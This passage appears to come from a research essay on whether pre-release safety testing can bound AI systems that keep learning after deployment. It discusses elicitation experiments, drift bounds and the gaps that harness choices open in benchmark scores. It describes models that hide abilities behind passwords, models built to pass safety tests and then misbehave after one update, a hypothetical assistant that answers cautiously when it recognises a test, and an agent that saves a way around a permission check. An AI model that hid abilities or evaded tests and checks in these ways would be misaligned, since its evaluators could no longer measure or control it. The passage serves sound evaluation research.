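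Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it has now done so. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back a new model. If a learning system failed a re-test, the developer would have to do something harder and withdraw a product that customers already rely on. It could reduce the disruption by saving each version that passes and restoring the last one, so that customers would lose only what the system had learned since.

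## The case that testing one version cannot bound a model that keeps learning

Re-testing at intervals works only if evaluators can estimate how much a system might improve before the next test. Critics of snapshot testing doubt that they can, because a test measures only the version tested, and what the system becomes later depends on experiences it hasn't had yet. Widening the safety margin doesn't solve this problem, because evaluators would still need a basis for choosing how wide to make it.

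### The tested model and the model in use

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the fact that developers freeze a model's weights before evaluators test it. People therefore use the same model that evaluators tested, and the results stay valid until the next version. If the weights keep changing during use, the model people use is no longer the one that was tested.

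Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known security flaws. Over six months, it could pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss flaws for legitimate reasons. It could start to refuse less often, because users who push back are usually honest and are satisfied when it gives in. It could also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and answer them more cautiously.

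Only the attack techniques are directly relevant to an upper bound on ability. Worst-case fine-tuning already removes refusals, and caution during tests changes the measurement without changing the skill. Even learning the attack techniques doesn't show that worst-case fine-tuning fails, because the evaluators only questioned CodeBot as it was. If they had first trained it on the best available material about security flaws, their score might already have accounted for what it later learned from its users.

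Barez compares the loss of validity to a half-life, because the old report describes the system less and less accurately as the system learns. If the system is tested constantly, it might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Chan shares this worry in the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?* and adds that current tests cost too much to run continually. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Evaluators can avoid teaching the system by testing a copy with its learning switched off, but they can't test that many copies.

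Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) makes a similar point about proof. It is already hard to guarantee how a fixed model will respond to every input, and for a model that changes its own weights, "the verification problem has no clear stopping point". Knoche thinks such models may be closer than people assume. In one experiment Knoche describes, researchers replaced frozen parts of a Llama 3 model with parts that update at different speeds, then taught it Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. A standard model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, while the version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it.

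This shows that a model can gain a skill during use and retain it. To exceed the bound, the model would have to learn the languages better than thorough fine-tuning could have taught them. Knoche is also unsure whether the method will work at larger scale, and Barez wrote in January that continual learning in the most advanced models was still "pretty far" off by the standards of AI forecasts.

### Studying how a system changes

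Barez sets memory features aside, since a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably cut a harmful pattern out of the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who include Barez, cover both kinds of learning. In their notation, each exchange moves the system from its internal state z to a new one. With U for the update mechanism, this is:

z_next = U(z, x, y, r)

Here x is the input, y the output and r the feedback. For CodeBot, x could be a request to repair a login page, y the repair and r the user's approval. The system that handles the next request is then slightly different. The output also influences later inputs, because users react to it and an agent chooses which tool to use next. A system therefore partly shapes its own training.

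The state is far too large to compare across systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarize it in a "behavioural profile" of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life histories. The score on a dangerous task is one entry in this profile. If R(T) is the set of all states that any copy of the system could reach by time T, the upper bound becomes:

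S(z) ≤ S(test) for every z in R(T)

Evaluators can measure only a handful of states, so they have to argue that none of the others scores higher.

Testing after every update would solve this problem, but it is impractical for a system that learns separately from each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two goals instead. Landscape characterization means mapping the profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them. This includes finding how far its capabilities can grow, which is their upper bound. Trajectory forecasting means predicting how a particular copy will change, based on its present state and upcoming inputs. Mapping is more useful against accidental change, while forecasting is more useful against an attacker who steers a copy with a series of harmless-looking requests.

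To build the map, evaluators would run copies of the system through many sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment. They could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause its learning, test it and let it continue. They would get a series of scores instead of one, perhaps 31% at the start, 36% after fifty sessions and 44% after a hundred.

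Those records would then train a predictive monitor, a model that estimates a system's later profile from its state and upcoming inputs, for example the chance that its hacking score will pass 60% within twenty sessions. The monitor should also raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict. The method is mostly a proposal so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence builds up within a single context.

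### Small differences that grow

A predictive monitor relies on similar systems with similar experiences staying similar. Chaotic systems don't behave this way. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the weather, but tiny errors in today's measurements grow until a long-range forecast is useless. In such a system, a small initial gap d(0) between two copies grows roughly as:

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt)

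The Lyapunov exponent, λ, sets how fast small differences grow. If two copies of an assistant differ by 0.1 points on a hacking test and the gap doubles every week, it reaches 10 points in under seven weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning systems could plausibly behave like this, because weight updates and memory management are complicated and nonlinear, but they don't demonstrate this behavior in a learning system.

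Chaos is a more serious problem for forecasts than for upper bounds. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next year, but we can safely say it will stay below 60°C. Copies of an assistant could likewise diverge unpredictably while all staying below the evaluator's score. Re-testing at intervals is more vulnerable to chaos because it depends on a growth rate, and a rate measured on one copy might be badly wrong for another.

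### End states that tests may miss

Many changing systems settle into an attractor, a state or group of states they tend toward, as a ball rolls into a valley. If there are several valleys, the ball's starting point determines where it ends up, so someone who always releases it on the same slope will find only one.

A system that takes notes could have several attractors, or stable patterns it can settle into, because its stored notes influence what it retrieves and does next. For example, most copies of an assistant might save notes on ordinary bug fixes, while one saves a working exploit, retrieves it, succeeds with it and saves more of the same kind. Approval from users would strengthen the habit. A ceiling set by testing could therefore be too low, since an end state that evaluators missed could score much higher than any they found.

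One example is enough to prove that either obstacle exists. If two nearly identical copies diverge exponentially, the system is chaotic, and if one run settles somewhere new, the map was incomplete. Ruling the obstacles out requires a claim about every state the system could reach, including states that no run has reached, so another run could always turn up an exception.

A finite number of tests can still support a statistical claim. If 1,000 independent and realistic simulations all end safely, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of typical histories end in danger. But if a million users each have a copy, 0.3% is 3,000 copies, and the bound has to hold for the highest-scoring one. The claim also doesn't cover attackers, who choose histories deliberately rather than at random.

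### Whether the bound fails or is only unproven

One objection is that fine-tuning and red-teaming already map what a system could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply only that evaluators do this without enough information about future use. That leaves the bound unproven, but it doesn't show that a carefully chosen training run sets the ceiling too low. They call both obstacles "avoidable" and leave it to experiments to determine how serious they are for a given system. They also give no example of a system whose later learning took it past its fine-tuned score.

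The case for the ceiling has a gap because it assumes that a system's score depends only on how much training it has had and on which examples. If a system can settle into different end states, the order of the examples also matters, and a system with less training than the evaluator's could in principle score higher. Evaluators can repeat the run with the examples in different orders and report the highest score. This makes the ceiling more credible but doesn't prove it, and the burden of proof is on the evaluators because they claim that the system is safe to release.

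The best evidence that a test of one version can mislead comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They prove that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still react very differently to the same training step. A toy model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second:

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Output for input 1 | Output after one training step |
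|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 11.01 |

The weights multiply to 1 in both models, so their outputs match for every input and no amount of questioning before the training step could tell them apart. The training step pushes both toward an output of 2 (with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss). How far each weight moves depends on the size of the other, so model B's large first weight makes its second weight jump from 0.1 to 1.1, and the output overshoots 2.

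Bakman and colleagues then trained language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved after a single update on harmless data. They built in this flaw deliberately, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not that it is common. The result also concerns tests that only prompt a frozen model. Worst-case fine-tuning changes the weights and could trigger the hidden misbehavior, so the theorem is a reason to prefer fine-tuning to prompting. But evaluators still learn only about the updates they try.

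*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes an extreme case, an imaginary system that passes every test at every stage and always fails on the next input beyond them. The paper argues that such a system is logically possible, but not that one is likely to arise by accident. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) also presents an impossibility result, but it includes a useful exception for a system that starts far from danger and can only change from one safe state to another. Such a system needs no further check. A developer who can restrict what a system learns may therefore be able to justify a bound that testing alone can't.

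### Limiting and reading what a system learns

Subramani, Arike and colleagues distinguish learning systems in a similar way in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026), the third post in their LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. They call updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. Both are matters of degree. They consider the risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque, as changes to weights often are. If a system learns by keeping notes in plain text, a developer can look for worrying entries and delete all the notes to get the tested model back. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that tests before release will be good enough for text-based systems with sufficiently bounded updates,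 even though months of real memory are hard to simulate.

For an upper bound on ability, limits matter more than legibility, because even a readable notebook can grow indefinitely.

Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to release unbounded, opaque learners to the public. But they expect open-source versions once the technology spreads, and companies could follow if these learners are much more capable. Companies might also keep such systems for internal research and sell frozen snapshots of them. A ceiling could then hold for each public product while the internal system kept learning without one.

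Barez suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be evaluated again if it strays too far. Barez also proposes logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. None of this was fully developed in January, but researchers have since made progress on measuring drift. *Where Did the Update Go?* (November 2026) applied four updates in a row, including one on medicine and one on law, to two language models. After ordinary updates, drift on questions outside the declared subjects reached 19.0% for a Qwen model and 41.1% for a Llama model. With a method called anchoring, it was 4.3% and 5.8%, below certified limits of 5.2% and 6.8%.

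These certificates limit side effects, so they would not stop a model from becoming dangerously good at a subject that its developer had declared. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) has a similar limitation, since its definition of a safe update leaves out how well the model performs on the new task. A small overall change could also include a large gain in one dangerous skill. Evaluators can use a drift bound to decide when to test again, but they would have to measure hacking ability to cap it.

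Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning mechanisms that are easier to predict. Under a contractive update rule, two copies that receive the same inputs become more alike. If each step shrinks the gap between them by 10%, only about an eighth of it remains after twenty steps. This would counter chaos but wouldn't cap ability, because the copies could converge on a dangerous level of skill. Two other proposals would limit learning directly. Developers could stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

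Later work has not settled whether this would be enough. Subramani and colleagues recommend research on trajectories in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post of their series, but write that they haven't thought enough about whether developers can get around the two obstacles. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to a system's descendants. In its example, a coding agent saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill, and a later model trained on the agent's work inherits the shortcut. Withdrawing the agent would not remove the shortcut from the later model, which would need its own test.

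### When learning restores filtered material

Some developers try to limit dangerous abilities by removing texts, such as material on biological weapons, from a model's initial training data. According to the third post by Subramani and colleagues, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues found this to be the strongest current defense against harmful fine-tuning. But a model that keeps learning could acquire the missing material from its users. An attacker could also supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than uploading a complete set of harmful examples to a fine-tuning service.

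In the fifth post, *Perspectives on continual learning*, Subramani and colleagues published answers from nine AI safety researchers. Everyone who answered the question expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities for harmful fine-tuning, but several had reservations about the filtering argument. One pointed out that many agents can already search the web for what their training left out. Two thought filtering would still usefully shape a model's early concepts and tendencies. Another suggested filtering what the system learns in use. This might be complicated, but it would be easier if the system kept text notes, because the filter could check what the system had kept as well as what it had seen.

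This problem is easier to handle in a worst-case test than an unknown attractor, because developers know what they removed. They can give that material to the evaluators, who can include it in the fine-tuning data and measure how much the model gains. If the evaluators leave it out, the ceiling may no longer hold once a user uploads a textbook that covers it.

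## How fully fine-tuning recovers abilities a model already has

Evaluators can't bound what a model will learn later if their fine-tuning misses what it can already do. The model could exceed the bound on the day of its release if a user found a better prompt. Normally nobody can check whether fine-tuning has missed an ability, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Some researchers have therefore hidden an ability in a model themselves and tested whether fine-tuning recovers it.

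### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming problems, a Deepseek model with seven billion weights learned to answer like Pythia-1B, a far smaller and worse model, when the password was missing.

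They then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. The locked model's score with the password shows what there is to recover, so the share that fine-tuning recovers is:

R = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model solves 5% of problems, solves 45% with the password and reaches 37% after fine-tuning, then R is 32/40, or 80%.

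In this study, a model counts as having an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

### What good demonstrations recovered

On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, training many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Without the password, one locked model got about 3% of mathematics problems right. After fine-tuning on 512 good demonstrations, it got roughly 45% right, about the same as with the password.

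Recovering the ability to answer multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize, whereas a whole program shows the model much more clearly what kind of answer it should give.

When the researchers fine-tuned a locked model on demonstrations from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, its performance in the other areas recovered too. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, although on multiple-choice questions the results varied by subject. It worked less well when the demonstrations came from a domain the researchers had not included when they locked the model.

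This is encouraging for an evaluator who has good examples of only some dangerous tasks. Examples from an expert in one kind of network attack might unlock a model's skill at others. But this only works for skills the model already has, and the evaluator can't tell in advance whether two tasks are similar enough.

Prompting did far worse than fine-tuning. Showing the locked model a few correct answers in the prompt didn't help, and neither did simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). Only prompts containing something very close to the real password improved its answers. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since they made no special effort to test or strengthen the locks against jailbreaks.

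### Where demonstrations fell short

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations left much of the ability hidden, even when there were many of them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its score when given the password. They pointed out that this weakened a safety test Anthropic ran in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous skills.

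Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can still fail to recover an ability if the model can't imitate them. In one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with faulty code. Fine-tuning on reference explanations never raised its score to the level it reached with the password, but using explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy brought it very close. The model had the ability in both cases, but the reference explanations probably didn't suit the way it worked.

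Evaluators may face the first problem more often today than in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations. Models have since reached that point in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Training such a model on a good mathematician's worked answers could make it look less able than it is, as training on the Llama 7B answers could.

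### When evaluators can only grade

If nobody can write good demonstrations, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In the simplest, called expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, a grader marked each answer right or wrong, and the model trained on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers.

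This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticizing code, but only when the locked model's starting answers were good enough. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. Weak starting answers are a problem because the first round may not produce enough correct ones to train on. A model that gets 20% of its answers right produces 128 correct ones out of 640, so all 64 training examples can be correct. A model that gets 3% right produces about 19, and the other 45 examples are wrong answers picked at random. That model still learns something, but more slowly, because most of its training examples are wrong.

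Reinforcement learning failed on a model locked to produce random text, because it found no good behavior to reward.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations of middling quality before reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. This supports Hubinger's suggestion to start with weak examples. The demonstrations don't have to be as good as the model's hidden ability, because they only have to get the model to succeed on some of its attempts.

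A low score after reinforcement learning is therefore much stronger evidence of a model's limits if the model occasionally succeeded at the start of training. If every attempt failed, the evaluator has learned little about what the model could do. Evaluators could report the success rate at both the start and end of training so readers can distinguish these cases.

### Locks that are harder to undo

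Greenblatt and colleagues worried that their locks were too easy to undo, because they had added them by fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes. They tested this by training small models on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task first and got the lock afterward, while others learned both together from the start. The models that learned both together needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same level, but the number was still small.

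In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made password-locked models that were harder to unlock. They adapted circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, so that the disruption applied whenever the password was missing. They then compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

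On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the true ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering could not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do, so a tester who only prompted that model would have concluded that it couldn't program. Hofstätter and colleagues also found that combining techniques tended to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access.

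These results are good evidence that fine-tuning is the best single method, but it may work better on these locked models than on abilities that are hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons. Their strong models had trained specifically on the task, so the hidden skill was probably easy to recover. The weak answers were also imitations of strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point, whereas a real model might never happen to try the right approach. A real ability might also be hidden for reasons far more complicated than a missing password.

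The experiments also used small models by today's standards, and they didn't cover a developer who deliberately makes a model resist fine-tuning.

### Gaps measured on real models

Real models have no password, so nobody can calculate R for them. Evaluators can only compare one setup with a better one. The difference between the two scores is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, because an even better setup may exist.

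*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure such gains systematically. It covers improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts, tools, and software that picks the best of several answers. To compare these, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Applying them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

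More recent work still treats ordinary test scores as minimums. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR regards the published numbers in its paper on time horizons (the length of tasks AI models can complete) as reasonable lower bounds, because proper elicitation can make a very large difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models reason at greater length and submit answers repeatedly, and also calls its results a conservative lower bound. It tried only one scaffold (the software that lets a model act in steps and use tools) and left out more elaborate ways of searching for a solution. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR's work in 2024 showed that better elicitation could matter more on some agent tasks than switching to a different version of the model.

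### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with human players. The harness, the software around the model, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games used for official scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to the harness, the official software used to run the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness also dropped the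 oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is easy to believe, since a person who forgot all their plans after each move would also play badly.

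ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores use one common setup without company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. By September it was publishing both kinds of score. In its standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort, from which the gap follows by subtraction:

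| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where a little reasoning gave a worse result than none. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have missed more than 80 points.

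At maximum effort, runs with the adapter, the better setup, cost about $17,000, while the standard runs cost about $26,000. Spending more on the standard harness would therefore have been a poor way to find out what Astra could do. This matters for evaluators who judge a test's quality by the effort put into it.

Comparing scores when both the model and the harness differ can mislead in the other direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness than the benchmark's standard one. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% suggests a jump of 92 points in under two months. About 55 of those points come from the new model, as measured in the standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

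The gap was still there in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%. The harness also affects which model ranks first. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the lead in the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists one score per model, apparently the higher one, and puts GPT-6.2 Astra first at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

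An evaluator who wants an upper bound on what a model can do needs to test it with the best setup that users could plausibly have, even if that setup suits only one company's model. ARC Prize's standard harness would be a bad choice for this purpose, although it is a sensible way to compare models because every model plays under the same conditions.

The example also shows that worst-case fine-tuning can fail in a way the password experiments couldn't detect. Astra's weights were the same in both columns of the table. If evaluators fine-tuned a model heavily on hacking and then tested it in software that discarded its reasoning after every command, the score might be far too low even if the training was excellent. Fine-tuning might teach the model to compensate by writing better notes, but nobody has shown that this would close a gap of 30 points or more.

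This mistake is especially serious for a learning system. The adapter helps by letting the model keep what it worked out earlier in the same game, which is a form of learning within a session. A test that discards those earlier results removes some of the learning that the bound is supposed to cover.

### A ceiling that researchers know in advance

Let A be the best score that the model could reach at release, with no further training, if someone found the ideal prompt and surrounding software. A worst-case test should at least satisfy:

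S(test) ≥ A

The password experiments support this inequality, or something close to it, when evaluators have either good demonstrations or both a reliable grader and a model that sometimes succeeds. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that evaluators must also run the test in good software. If these conditions hold, evaluators can reasonably trust the fine-tuned score as a ceiling on what a frozen model will do for users who can only prompt it.

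The bound on a learning system is a different claim, S(test) ≥ S(t), and S(t) can rise above A. Password experiments can't test whether the bound holds when S(t) is above A, because the score with the password is the most there was to recover. If a locked model scores 45% with the password and 45% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered the full score. But if a year of use would have raised the same model's score to 60%, the experiment doesn't show whether the evaluator's fine-tuning could have reached 60% too.

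Greenblatt and colleagues set out to study abilities that a prompt could in principle bring out, and they excluded very large fine-tuning runs that teach a model something new. They warn that locked models may provide little evidence about the harm a model could cause after fine-tuning or with new tools, which can expand what it can do.

These results could still support much of the case for the ceiling if learning from use only drew out abilities the model had at release. S(t) would then never exceed A, and a test that recovered everything the model could do at release would also cover everything it could do later.

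## Whether later gains draw out old abilities or teach new ones

A system that gets better at hacking through use may be showing skill it already had at release, or it may be learning something new. A modest amount of fine-tuning before release should have brought out any skill it already had. If the system is learning, evaluators have to estimate how much it will learn over months of work, which is much harder than measuring what it can do today.

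A hidden ability and a missing one produce the same scores at first, so comparing scores before and after a period of use can't show whether the model gained a new ability or revealed an old one. In password experiments such as *The Elicitation Game*, researchers know the ability was there because they hid it. For an ordinary model, they have to look at how it improves, especially how much information the training had to supply.

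### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They start from the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. If that probability is p, the loss is −log₂(p) bits, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of 87% gives a loss of about 0.2 bits.

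The paper explains the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first one in a code based on the model's predictions, so an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer.

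Some of those bits went on details that even the trained model can't predict. Subtracting them leaves the information that the model absorbed and can apply to new questions, which is the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_final

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_final is the trained model's average loss on new test examples of the same kind.

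Suppose a model trains on five examples and ends with a test loss of 0.2 bits:

| Example | Loss before training on it | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The EDL is 2.1 bits. If a second model needs 1,000 examples, and its loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2, its average loss is 1.1 bits. The sum is then about 1,100 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of about 900. Both models started and finished at the same loss, but the second absorbed more than 400 times as much information. The first was probably using an ability it already had, while the second was probably learning a new one.

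A model that already has an ability may only need to learn which kind of answer people want. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may be enough to rule out all but one. That example contains very little information, but it can improve the model's answers to every later sum.

The two cases also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In the first invented case, the model absorbs 0.42 bits per example over five examples. If training continued to fifty, the total would still be 2.1 bits, or 0.042 per example. In the second case, the model would absorb about 0.09 bits per example if training stopped after 100 examples, 0.45 after 500, and 0.9 after the full 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as the mark of elicitation and an initial rise as the mark of teaching. The rise occurs because a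 new skill often has many parts. In their simplified model of a task with 100 separate concepts, the information absorbed per example peaks at about 179 examples, when training has covered most of the concepts.

Training on random answers is a useful check on the EDL, which should be close to zero however long the training lasts, because memorizing those answers won't help a model with new questions. Answer formats can distort the measure, since a model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" before it learns anything about the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

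They report both patterns in companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, using models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion). In one experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, multiplication written with an operator. Training on the target task, which had previously seemed to teach a new ability, then seemed to draw out an existing one, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

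That result is a problem if evaluators measure the ceiling only once. Ordinary use could teach a system the prerequisites for a dangerous task without teaching the task itself. An attacker could then teach the rest with a handful of examples that would have achieved little at release.

### How little training can be enough

If a model already has an ability, a very small change to its weights should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold only 3,200 bits, so most of what the improved model could do must have depended on weights that stayed the same.

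In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning to train 13 extra numbers, totaling 26 bytes, which shift the weights in directions fixed in advance. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, which the model has to store along with the useful ones, whereas a reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of it is relevant.

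Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. The size of the gain depends heavily on the setup, which fits this explanation. In a second comparison, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so it had little to gain on that test. Across six mathematics tests, however, training the 13 numbers still produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. Llama models responded less to such small changes, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

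The training data can be just as small. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its score on the MATH500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same result. Training also worked well with another problem, which was to calculate the speed of the wind on a sail. The correct answer is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of its attempts before this training, but the answer key wrongly listed 12.8. The model seems unlikely to have learned new mathematics from that problem.

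Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to fixing the format of the model's answers. Training the model to vary its output more, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by about 27 points. The original score of 36% therefore understated what the model could do.

Later studies found similar effects outside mathematics. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) used EDL to study arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance.

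As in the password experiments, evaluators may not need many examples to bring out an existing ability, but training on a small dataset can still take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues' model made 1,024 attempts at its one problem in every training step, or more than a million over 1,000 steps. The experiments also show only that a few examples can bring out existing abilities, not that most of what a system gains from use will be of this kind, especially on subjects that its developer removed from the original training data.

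Evaluators can save computing power by freezing the model and training a small add-on, but the add-on can learn only a limited amount. Donoway and colleagues report that it performs worse than full fine-tuning once it has to absorb too many bits per trainable weight. A test that uses a small add-on could therefore bring out existing abilities well but underestimate how much the model could learn.

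### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning is especially relevant to deployed systems, because they can receive rewards for their own work. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

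The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

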